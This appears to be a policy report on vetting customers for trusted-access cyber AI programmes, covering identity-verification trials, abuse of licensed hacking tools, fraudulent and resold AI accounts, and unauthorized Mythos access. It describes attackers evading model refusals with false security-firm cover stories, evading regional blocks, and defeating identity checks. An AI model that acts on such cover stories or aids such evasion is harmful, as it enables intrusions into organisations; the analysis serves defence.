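GAO ran too few tests to estimate a false acceptance rate. With one success in three applications, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The investigators also left their premises empty in 2016, while a determined attacker might have made more effort. The tests are better evidence of which checks stopped a false company (a visit, or a call to whoever issued the document) and which did not.

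### Forged documents and borrowed faces

The US Department of Homeland Security has measured error rates for software that checks identity documents and selfies. These were laboratory trials of products that vendors submitted, so the results may show the software at its best.

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven systems that try to tell genuine identity documents from fraudulent ones. It used documents from Maryland and California, and fakes that its investigators' laboratory helped supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only two systems met the minimum standard for rejecting fakes, three met the standard for accepting genuine documents, and one met both.

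Results varied widely between systems. One accepted just under 5.7% of the fakes but failed the standard for technical errors. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes.

If 10,000 people applied for access, 100 of them with forged documents, the system that was easiest on honest users would admit about 14 forgers and turn away about 59 legitimate applicants. Another would admit at least 10 forgers and turn away more than 9,600 legitimate applicants. Turning away more honest people didn't guarantee that a system would stop forgers.

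If each forgery has an independent 13.8% chance of getting past the software, an attacker with ten forgeries would get at least one through 77% of the time. With a 5.7% chance, the attacker would succeed 44% of the time. These figures are too high if the software treats similar forgeries alike, but then a forgery that works once might also work at every company using the same software.

Matching a selfie to the photo on a document went better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the trial involved 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers. Ten of the systems met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some had trouble with the early step of cropping the face from the document.

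Document checks and selfie checks stop different frauds, so a good selfie check doesn't make up for a bad document check. If an attacker uses someone else's genuine passport, the document check should pass it, and the developer depends on the selfie check to detect that the faces differ. If the attacker forges a passport with their own photo, the faces match and only the document check can catch the fraud. Both checks will pass an accomplice who applies with their own genuine passport and face and then hands over the account.

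Attackers can also try to fool the camera with a presentation attack, holding up a photo, a screen or a mask in place of a live face. The 2025 trial included 18 systems meant to detect such attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested similar software in 2023 and found that no product caught every type of attack.

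An injection attack sends fake video directly to the software, bypassing the camera. MITRE, a US research organisation, published a case in which testers used face-swapped video to get past identity checks on a phone, according to InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025). The testers worked for iProov, which sells protection against such attacks. The case shows that the attack can work but doesn't give a failure rate.

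Both AI developers check identity documents, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, so these trials are directly relevant to their programmes. But the department did not name the seven document systems, so outsiders can't tell whether either developer uses one of the better ones. The trial also covered documents from only two American states, while Anthropic accepts passports, which may be easier or harder to forge. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reported that Homeland Security withheld the document error rates from an earlier round to avoid helping fraudsters, and that an official, Arun Vemury, would only call them "quite large".

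Systems with published figures accepted roughly 6% to 14% of fakes. These rates cover one step in an application, so they are a better guide to individual applications for Defense Access than to applications for Red Team Access, where an impostor must fake much more.

### Running such a test on an AI programme

An outside researcher can't copy these experiments without permission, because a false application would breach OpenAI's contract. A developer could authorize a test without telling its reviewers, or a government body such as GAO or the UK's AI Security Institute could arrange one with the developer's senior managers. Researchers who wanted to stay independent could follow the bank study and apply truthfully on behalf of real companies with different risk profiles. They would learn whether reviewers scrutinize riskier companies more closely, but not how often reviewers approve false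 applications.

Measuring a low false acceptance rate would take many applications. If a developer turned down all 30 false applicants in a test, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that it was below 1%, the developer would have to turn down all of about 300. A test that large might be feasible with false individual applicants to Defense Access. Nobody is likely to build 300 convincing security firms with staff and client histories, so a test of Red Team Access would have to be more like GAO's, with a handful of false firms and a careful record of how each one was detected.

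The testers should also send in honest applicants with short track records, such as new firms and lone researchers. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everyone who looks unfamiliar.

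## What happened when hacking tools were sold only to vetted buyers

Leaked chats, captured malware and court cases show some of the ways criminals have got round customer checks. The closest precedent for the AI programmes is attack-simulation software, which security teams use to imitate an intruder. Its makers have tried for years to sell only to people who attack systems with permission.

### The tools and the checks on buyers

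The best-known of these products are Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel. Both are used after someone has broken into a network, perhaps through a phishing email. The user plants a small program on the first machine and controls it remotely to run commands and move on to other machines. A hospital's red team does this to find out whether the security staff would notice, while a ransomware gang does it to reach as many machines as possible before encrypting them. In December 2020, Chetan Nayak, a former red-team tester, released Brute Ratel, which he built to evade the software that companies use to detect intruders.

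Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, screens every order and trial request for signs of deception. It checks foreign buyers against US government lists of prohibited parties and considers whether each buyer has a plausible use for the tool. It also puts a customer identifier in the files the licensed product generates. Nayak's team checked a buyer's business and work history, required a company email address and took payment only by bank wire, according to CIS's *Brute Ratel*. Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* reports that he had about 350 customers in May 2022, each paying $2,500 per user for a year.

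*Nighthawk*, by the British firm MDSec, describes stricter checks on buyers of its rival tool of the same name. MDSec asks for the buyer's beneficial owner because it expects attackers to try shell companies, and it usually meets buyers in a two-hour video demonstration. Customers must buy at least three licences, which shuts out individuals and one-person teams, including honest researchers who work alone. MDSec acknowledges public criticism of this rule but says it makes vetting much easier because few buyers other than established teams enquire. The company said it had seen no abuse of Nighthawk at the time of writing, which is encouraging, though it is the seller's own account.

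Asking about purpose can catch an impostor who would pass an identity check. Strategic Cyber, the company that made Cobalt Strike before Fortra bought it, once received a trial request that appeared to come from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real and the company had no concerns about its identity or location, but it refused because it couldn't see why such a small force would need Cobalt Strike. A few days later it got an oddly written reply from an account labelled "Minolta Copier", and concluded that somebody had hacked the department's printer. The same attacker might have succeeded by hacking a large security firm's printer instead, because a request from such a firm would have looked normal.

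### How Brute Ratel reached criminals

In May 2022, somebody uploaded a file disguised as a job applicant's CV to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. None of the 56 products that scanned it flagged it as malicious. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the file installed Brute Ratel. The team traced related activity to suspected victims in the Americas, including a Mexican textile manufacturer, and thought the activity was highly unlikely to be authorised testing.

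BleepingComputer's article *Hacking groups move from Cobalt Strike to newer Brute Ratel toolkit* gave two explanations of how attackers had obtained licences. Nayak said that a disgruntled employee of one of his customers had leaked the licence used in the attacks Unit 42 reported. He identified the customer from the malicious files and revoked the licence. Vitali Kremez, head of the threat intelligence company AdvIntel, said that former members of the Conti ransomware group had set up false US companies to pass Nayak's verification.

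Nayak's and Kremez's accounts could both be true, since they may concern different licences. Nayak had the sales records, but he had a reason to prefer an account in which his checks had worked, and he did not answer BleepingComputer's questions about verification. Kremez's claim is plausible, given how easily the consultants invented by Findley and colleagues could get anonymous companies, but the only source for it is Kremez's statement to BleepingComputer. Kremez didn't name the companies or say how many there were. CIS repeated the claim and credited BleepingComputer, so its report is not independent confirmation.

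There is better evidence that Conti got past the check on Cobalt Strike, using a real company rather than a fake one. In early 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of the gang's internal chats. Krebs on Security (2022) found from the chats that Conti had spent $60,000 and several months getting a valid Cobalt Strike licence. About half the money apparently paid for the licence, and the other half went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang. The members had no obvious reason to invent the expense in messages to each other.

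Fortra could have confirmed through a business register that this company was real, and a check on beneficial owners would have identified its true owners. Fortra could have discovered the deception only by learning why the company wanted the tool or seeing who used it. The $30,000 fee is a rare example of what someone actually paid to get past customer vetting. Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021, so the whole purchase cost it about 0.03% of a year's revenue.

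Nayak lost the power to revoke licences a few months after he used it. On 13 September 2022, someone uploaded a full copy of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal. A Russian-speaking group then removed the licence check, and the altered copy spread through criminal forums. Nayak accused MDSec of the leak. BushidoToken (2022) called the accusation unfounded in *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* and added that nobody knew who had uploaded the file. It is therefore unclear whether a fraudulent customer, a careless one or a thief was responsible.

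A newer case involves Shellter Elite, which testers use to get programs past security software. In July 2025 its makers confirmed that criminals had used a copy to spread password-stealing malware. They said their "rigorous vetting process" had prevented such incidents since February 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries*. SecurityWeek reported that the copy came from a company that had recently bought licences. The makers identified the company only after Elastic Security Labs, which had discovered the attacks, gave them samples.

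### Whether the checks on Brute Ratel limited the damage

In *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher reports that from September 2022 to March 2023, the security company Sophos detected Brute Ratel fewer than 20 times among its customers, excluding tests, and detected Cobalt Strike thousands of times. Many defenders had expected Brute Ratel to replace Cobalt Strike among criminals once the cracked copy was out.

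Gallagher suggests that Nayak's efforts to protect later versions may have limited them to attackers who could hide a purchase behind a front company. That would be a success for licence control, but it is only one of several explanations. Some criminals disliked the interface. Security companies had also studied the leaked copy and improved their defences against it, which gave criminals less reason to use it. Anyone who already had a working cracked copy of Cobalt Strike could also avoid learning a new tool.

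Criminals could also buy newer versions of Brute Ratel from each other. Gallagher found sellers asking $4,000 for a recent copy, $1,000 more than Nayak then charged, and others renting out access by the year. The one-third markup suggests that the checks made the tool only slightly harder to get for criminals who knew where to find sellers.

Brute Ratel's low numbers may not have lasted either. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists it among the ten most common threats that the British security company tracked in 2025. Bridewell counted servers, while Gallagher counted detections on customers' machines, so comparing their figures can't show how much its use grew.

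### Cobalt Strike's main problem was copying

Conti's secret purchase was unusual. Most criminals who used Cobalt Strike did not need to deceive Fortra, because they could get a stolen, cracked copy of an old version. Britain's National Crime Agency says criminals have downloaded pirated copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s. In November 2020, somebody also published source code for version 4.0 on GitHub, according to Thomas's *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*. Better vetting of new customers could not stop criminals from using these copies.

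Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, went to court to stop criminals using cracked copies of the software. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York let the three organisations disrupt the servers that criminals used to control the copies. They relied partly on copyright law, which let them sue in civil court instead of waiting for a criminal case.

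The police followed in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which the National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to the companies hosting them, and 593 (86%) were offline by the end of the week, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). The operation took more than two and a half years to prepare.

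In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. A separate notice, Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025), referred instead to copies "in circulation", which is a much bigger claim because it includes copies on criminals' own computers that nobody can count. Bob Erdman, who leads research and development at Fortra, said in TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse* that the figure refers to the number of systems that Fortra and its partners can see online each day.

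The number of servers visible each day can fall sharply even if just as many criminals are using the tool. Suppose criminals start 100 servers a week and each stays online for five weeks. About 500 are visible on any given day. If takedowns cut each server's life to one week, only about 100 are visible, an 80% drop, though criminals still start 100 a week. Fortra says its takedowns did get much faster and now take less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. It has not said how much of the actual 80% drop came from faster takedowns. Shorter-lived servers do make an attacker's work harder, so the campaign was worthwhile even if faster takedowns account for most of the drop.

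Other companies' counts suggest that Cobalt Strike remained very common. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributes more than half of the control servers it found for offensive security tools in 2025 to Cobalt Strike. The share was about two-thirds in 2024, but Recorded Future also began tracking more tools and describes the decline in Cobalt Strike detections as slight. Bridewell saw over 6,000 addresses running it during 2025. These figures don't disprove Fortra's, because they cover a later period and may include some authorised testing. A yearly count of addresses can also stay high while the daily number falls, if criminals keep replacing the servers they lose.

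Some criminals have switched tools. Erdman reported growing use of similar products as pressure on Cobalt Strike increased. Bridewell's second most common threat in 2025 was Sliver, an open-source tool that anyone can download. Attackers can similarly avoid an AI developer's checks by using open-weight models.

### Software on a customer's machine and a model behind an account

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on servers that they or their cloud partners run, which changes what happens after a bad approval.

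| | Attack-simulation software | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | A copy to run on its own machines | An account |
| How the maker discovers misuse | Often from samples that outsiders find | From its own logs, if it keeps and examines them |
| How the maker ends access | By revoking the licence, which stops working once someone cracks the software | By closing the account |
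| What connects an attack to a customer | An identifier in the tool's files, unless someone removes it | The logs, since an exploit may carry no mark |
| Number of customers | About 350 for Brute Ratel in May 2022 | About 2,000 organisations and workspaces in OpenAI's Daybreak by September 2026 |

The worst failure of the Cobalt Strike checks, cracked copies that circulated for years, should not recur with a hosted model. A customer of Anthropic can copy Mythos's answers but not the model itself, so a dishonest customer can't post it on a criminal forum for others to use. A thief would have to take the model from the developer or its cloud partner, which customer vetting does nothing to prevent. The developer can also cut off a customer without a court order or a hosting company's cooperation. The cracked copies of Cobalt Strike are therefore weak evidence against vetting AI customers.

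Developers get this advantage only if they notice the misuse. Nayak and Shellter's makers could identify the customer once they saw the malicious files, but outside researchers discovered both cases. OpenAI and Anthropic can read the requests while an attack is happening. If they don't read the logs until a victim complains, they will rely on outsiders to discover misuse, much as Nayak did.

A hosted account is easier to share than a copy of Cobalt Strike in one respect, because the second user needs only a login or key and doesn't have to install or crack anything. The owner can lend the account for an afternoon or resell access one request at a time. MDSec tries to limit sharing of its downloads by requiring each user to sign in with multi-factor authentication and refusing to distribute Nighthawk through API keys. Anthropic is adopting similar rules for Defense Access, but a customer can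 still share an account by submitting another person's requests.

AI developers also have more customers to check, but this is a weaker excuse for light vetting than it seems. If OpenAI held a two-hour video meeting with each of its 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, the meetings would take 4,000 hours, or about a year's work for two employees. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, so it could afford that, even if it also met the applicants it refused. If 200,000 organisations applied, the meetings would take about 200 employees a year, and it would make more sense to hold them only for the higher tiers.

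AI developers face almost the same risk of a genuine company acting for somebody else, as in Conti's purchase. Such a company could have accreditation, certified testers and years of honest work for real clients, and could meet every documentary requirement for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Fortra had little chance of discovering what happened after the sale, but an AI developer could compare the company's requests with the work it described and ask for the client's written permission when the two don't match.

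## How attackers have obtained AI accounts under false pretences

Developers and security companies have published many cases of attackers who opened AI accounts under false names or paid a middleman for access. The cases are good evidence of the methods attackers use, but not of how often each method works, because a developer can describe only the accounts it has noticed.

The companies that publish these cases also have their own interests. Anthropic, which has published the most detailed accounts, competes with the Chinese companies it accuses. WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to go public when it published its longest report in September 2026. Three of the accused companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the first allegations in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a congressional committee that employees of DeepSeek, one of the accused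 companies, had found ways around its access restrictions. The general pattern is therefore fairly credible, but the exact counts are Anthropic's own.

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary accounts, which people can open with far less scrutiny than a trusted-access programme applies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no malicious cyber activity on the company's Fable or Mythos models. This is only weak evidence that vetting works, because few organisations could use Mythos in those months and Fable, which is on general sale, has strong cyber safeguards. The attackers in the report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. From April, members of the Cyber Verification Program could use Opus and Sonnet with fewer blocks, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the attackers had that approval.

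### The false security firm

The best-known case is GTG-1002, an attack that Linder and colleagues cited as an example of a serious operation split into small requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the attack in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

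Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this training by falsely telling Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests.

The operators told this story to the model, not to a person reviewing an application. Anthropic doesn't say what names or payment details they gave when they opened their accounts, and the Cyber Verification Program did not exist until the following April. The case therefore shows that attackers can mislead a model about their purpose, but not that this group could have fooled a human reviewer. Attackers have told Google's Gemini model similar stories. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one group that posed as researchers auditing a router, and Google has also caught attackers posing as students.

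If the group behind GTG-1002 had told its cover story to a developer's reviewers instead, they probably would not have exposed it by checking a passport, a selfie and a business register. A state intelligence service can recruit an accomplice to apply, and it can either name a real security firm or register its own.

If the operators had named a real firm, a call to that firm could have exposed them, much as a check with the state exposed GAO's forged licence. But if the group had set up its own firm, the call would have reached its own people, who could have vouched for the operators.

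Permission from the targets would have been much harder to fake. A reviewer could have asked for each target's written consent and phoned two or three of them to confirm it. Under its current rules, Anthropic asks a small testing firm for evidence from only one client. The group could have done one honest job for a real client, submitted the paperwork and then attacked 30 other organisations. To catch that, the developer would have to ask for proof of permission again whenever a new target appeared in the customer's requests.

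Evidence of skill would not have exposed the group, and might have helped it. Anthropic describes another espionage group, apparently based in Changsha, China, that found several unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. A criminal whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into and extorted two companies that also paid this person bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000. If so, a reviewer who saw only the payments would have taken the criminal for an honest researcher.

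Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 from its sustained activity, with Claude making several requests a second at the peak, and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. Comparing the activity with a record of normal use, like the one a bank keeps for each customer, might have exposed the group sooner, because a small testing firm would not normally work on 30 organisations at once.

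### Accounts opened in bulk

The largest frauds have come from companies that want to copy a model's abilities. They train their own models on a strong model's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude and does not sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The three companies bought access through proxy services, which open or acquire accounts and pass their customers' requests through them. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. It also mixed the requests meant to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests, which made the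 copying harder to detect.

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave account numbers for four of them, from which it is possible to work out roughly how busy each account was:

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
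| Z.ai | 273 | About 770,000 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks much like an ordinary customer, so a developer could probably spot Moonshot's accounts only by noticing what they had in common. An Alibaba account at its busiest would have stood out more, but Alibaba could keep going after losing accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. The first pool had relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from private homes, all of which a fraudster can get without showing identification.

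People who misuse a model for hacking or surveillance seem to need far fewer accounts than those who copy one in bulk. One Iranian operator who developed malware used free accounts in 16 supposed organisations, each with a single user. Two Iranian surveillance units used 16 accounts between them. If an identity check added $200 (an invented figure) to the cost of each false account, replacing Alibaba's banned pool would have cost about $1 million, while 16 accounts would have cost $3,200. Checks on ordinary accounts could therefore make bulk copying much more expensive but barely inconvenience a small group of hackers.

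An account's past behaviour may not reveal its owner's plans either. A group of Russian freelancers opened accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began using Claude to develop software for armed drones in mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to them, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. The freelancers may not have intended that work as a disguise, but a developer that checked their history would have found mostly real civilian jobs.

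According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company that had no obvious link to it. The company sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to any Chinese model, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the company to collect customers' exchanges with the models as training material. Only a check on the company's beneficial owner could have connected it to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't say whether the company applied for accounts in its own name, so it is unclear whether any developer had the chance to make that check.

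In February, two months before it launched the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic said the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts were educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations. It said it had strengthened verification for all three, but didn't say how many security research accounts were false, what their owners had claimed or how the new checks worked. This suggests that people will pose as researchers even for benefits much smaller than access to an unrestricted cyber model.

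### Getting round regional controls

Anthropic blocks users in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and doesn't sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Many of the users it caught had faked their location. Some connected through rented servers in the United States or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and some used foreign phone numbers. Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A location check alone therefore mainly stops people who don't try to get round it. Requiring a passport would make the deception harder, but a user could still borrow the identity of somebody in a permitted country.

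Bans did not keep one operator off Claude for long. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in blocked countries access to Claude. The platform sent their requests through American servers and used a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic banned every account it could link to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was running the platform on consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The researchers could also still reach Claude through partner services that kept no records.

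Anthropic concluded from its biological cases that it would need information about accounts and institutions, and some retained data, to offer its most sensitive capabilities safely. The Cyber Verification Program already asks for both. Data retention would have been particularly useful against this platform, because Anthropic could have read the researchers' requests without waiting for a classifier to block one.

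Even a perfect identity check on an account holder doesn't identify the people using the account through a relay. Anthropic found one account, created from a random email address shortly before use, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A passport check at sign-up would have revealed the reseller's name at most.

Moonshot passed requests from customers of its own Kimi model to Claude and showed them Claude's answers without telling them. One of these customers, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. This user had not lied to Anthropic or tried to get round its controls, but was still using a model that Anthropic doesn't offer in China. A developer that vets a company for a stronger cyber model also faces the risk that unvetted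 people will use the model through that company, which may be why Anthropic doesn't accept applications for products that let a customer's own clients write prompts.

### The resale market

Attackers can rent access from people who create false accounts for a living. Google Threat Intelligence Group described two China-linked groups that used or tried to use tools from this trade. One tried a publicly available program that is supposed to register premium accounts automatically, pass the phone and anti-robot checks, and cancel each subscription immediately. The other used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that several users can share them. Google suggests that developers look for the network addresses these pooling services use.

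*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a study by the identity software company Okta, reports that the resellers offer discounts of 70% to 90%, so a buyer might pay $10 to $30 for access worth $100. Okta could see that one reseller had nearly 900 active users because the operators had left part of their system exposed. It found more than half a dozen such services advertised and believes there are many more. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that buyers can pay for a subscription, a number of tokens or a number of requests.

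Resellers can charge so little because they often pay nothing. The one with 900 users collected $100 credits that Amazon's cloud service gives to new customers, then spent them on Claude. Others seek startup credits, worth up to $100,000 from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google. The work is highly automated. At one AI video company that offered free trials, Okta recorded more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 each.

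An identity check could make reselling small credits unprofitable even if it weren't very accurate. If a false identity cost $150 and the credit was worth $100, the reseller would lose money on every account. But $150 would be trivial to someone claiming a $100,000 startup credit, who could also afford a registered company and a convincing website.

Advertisements for AI accounts are weak evidence of what buyers get. Sophos found sellers offering shared accounts and access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on criminal forums, but the two sellers it described were new to those forums. One group that Anthropic investigated claimed to sell cheap access to Claude, then sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins.

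Criminals also stockpile accounts that have already passed identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who automated sign-ups on exchanges and online marketplaces, including some identity-verification steps, and saved the verified accounts for later. The criminal also sent victims to a copy of a verification page that passed everything on to the real one. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminal took over the verified session. Software that compared the document with the face would not have detected a problem, because both belonged to the same person. Anthropic doesn't report that the criminal did this to an AI developer, but some of Anthropic's own checks rely on the same kinds of evidence.

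Google found that average underground prices for AI account credentials had more than doubled during 2026, according to SecurityBrief. Those prices cover stolen accounts as well as false ones. The reports from Google, Okta and Anthropic don't give a price for an account approved to use a stronger cyber model, so there is no market estimate of how hard such approval is to get.

### Whether identity checks have changed this

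The reports from Anthropic, Google and Okta give no figures comparing fraud before and after a developer introduced an identity check. The closest they come is Anthropic's account of Moonshot. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, and tightened verification for some programmes. Between May and July, Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges, and Moonshot used 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. The tighter checks didn't stop Moonshot, but they covered only students, security researchers and startups, so Moonshot could have opened more accounts of other kinds. Anthropic may also have become better at finding Moonshot's accounts.

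Underground prices may have risen because checks made accounts scarcer or because more criminals wanted the latest models. SecurityBrief links the trade to the cost of premium access and computing, which points more towards demand.

Anthropic can demand identification from ordinary accounts when it detects signs of resale or use from a blocked country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This spares most honest customers from showing a passport, but it lets an attacker use an account until the check. In that time, a reseller can use up a $100 credit, and an intruder may get a working exploit. Trusted-access programmes check applicants before granting access, so they should work better against attackers who need only brief access.

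The developers' best argument for checks is that they make accounts scarce. Fraudsters like to spread requests over thousands of accounts so that each one looks ordinary. If Moonshot had had only 50 accounts instead of 5,380, each would have had to send about 600 requests a day to carry the same traffic, and Anthropic could have noticed them far more easily. OpenAI's limit on reusing an identity document also makes accounts scarcer, but only where OpenAI requires organisation verification. Kirk recommends passkeys, sign-in credentials that are hard to produce or share in bulk, and says Okta hasn't seen any in the sign-up fraud it tracks. That is encouraging, though fraudsters may just prefer services that don't require passkeys.

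Identity checks should also speed up bans by giving a developer another way to link an operator's accounts. Anthropic has already linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and identical timing, and traced them to specific researchers at the company, apparently without identity documents. Such documents would be most useful against operators who take care not to leave those other clues.

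In two of Anthropic's cases, users got past the controls on who could open an account, but the model's safeguards seem to have kept them from getting what they wanted. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities through fraudulent accounts but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A researcher in a blocked country used Claude for risky work on bird flu for weeks, but Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models. An impostor approved for a stronger cyber model would face fewer of these safeguards.

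Anthropic has seen attackers try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes, AI vendors and evaluators, but it describes only one attempt in detail, by the Russian-speaking criminal who stockpiled verified accounts. The criminal wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, tried more than a dozen routes and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed every time. The attacks Anthropic describes relied on breaking into other companies' systems, not on a false application, so they don't show how a reviewer would have responded to one.

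A developer could measure the effect of identity checks fairly easily. It could require them for a randomly chosen half of new accounts in a group with a high rate of fraud, such as startups claiming credits, and compare how many accounts in each half it later banned for resale or misuse. It should also count how many honest customers gave up when asked for a passport, and how many banned operators returned within a month.

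## Stolen credentials, contractors and insiders at approved customers

An attacker who gets a login from someone with approved access doesn't have to apply, so stricter vetting of applicants wouldn't stop them. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a genuine login to access Anthropic's most restricted model on the day the company announced it.

### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private Discord channel reportedly began using it the same day. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* says the channel's members looked for information about unreleased AI models, partly with bots that searched sites such as GitHub for references to them.

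One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so had legitimate access to some of the company's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, to locate the model. The group knew how Anthropic had named the web addresses of earlier models and guessed that Mythos would follow the same pattern. If that account is right, this person's login worked for Mythos even though nobody had approved them to use it.

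The outsiders came in through a computer system reserved for Anthropic's vendors, a small number of which help it develop models, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). This required no mistake by any Glasswing member, all of whom Anthropic had chosen by hand.

Even the guess at the address depended on earlier break-ins elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, thieves had got into Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group had compromised. They reportedly took about four terabytes of data. The theft from Mercor apparently helped outsiders misuse a login at another supplier.

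The group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites (The Decoder, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*). It avoided hacking, reportedly in part because such requests might have alerted Anthropic. A member said the group was interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them" (Security Boulevard, *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model*, 2026). Bloomberg published the story on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The group still had access then (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026), so it had used the model for about two weeks. It also got Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency (Tech Brew, 2026).

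Some parts of this story have much better support than others:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating reported access through a vendor's environment | Anthropic's own statement |
| The access did not extend beyond the vendor or affect Anthropic's systems | Anthropic, which said it had no evidence of either |
| The group could use Mythos | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
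| The group got in on 7 April and used the model regularly afterwards | Bloomberg's unnamed source, and possibly the documents Bloomberg viewed |
| The group did no cybersecurity work | Bloomberg's source |
| The group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source |

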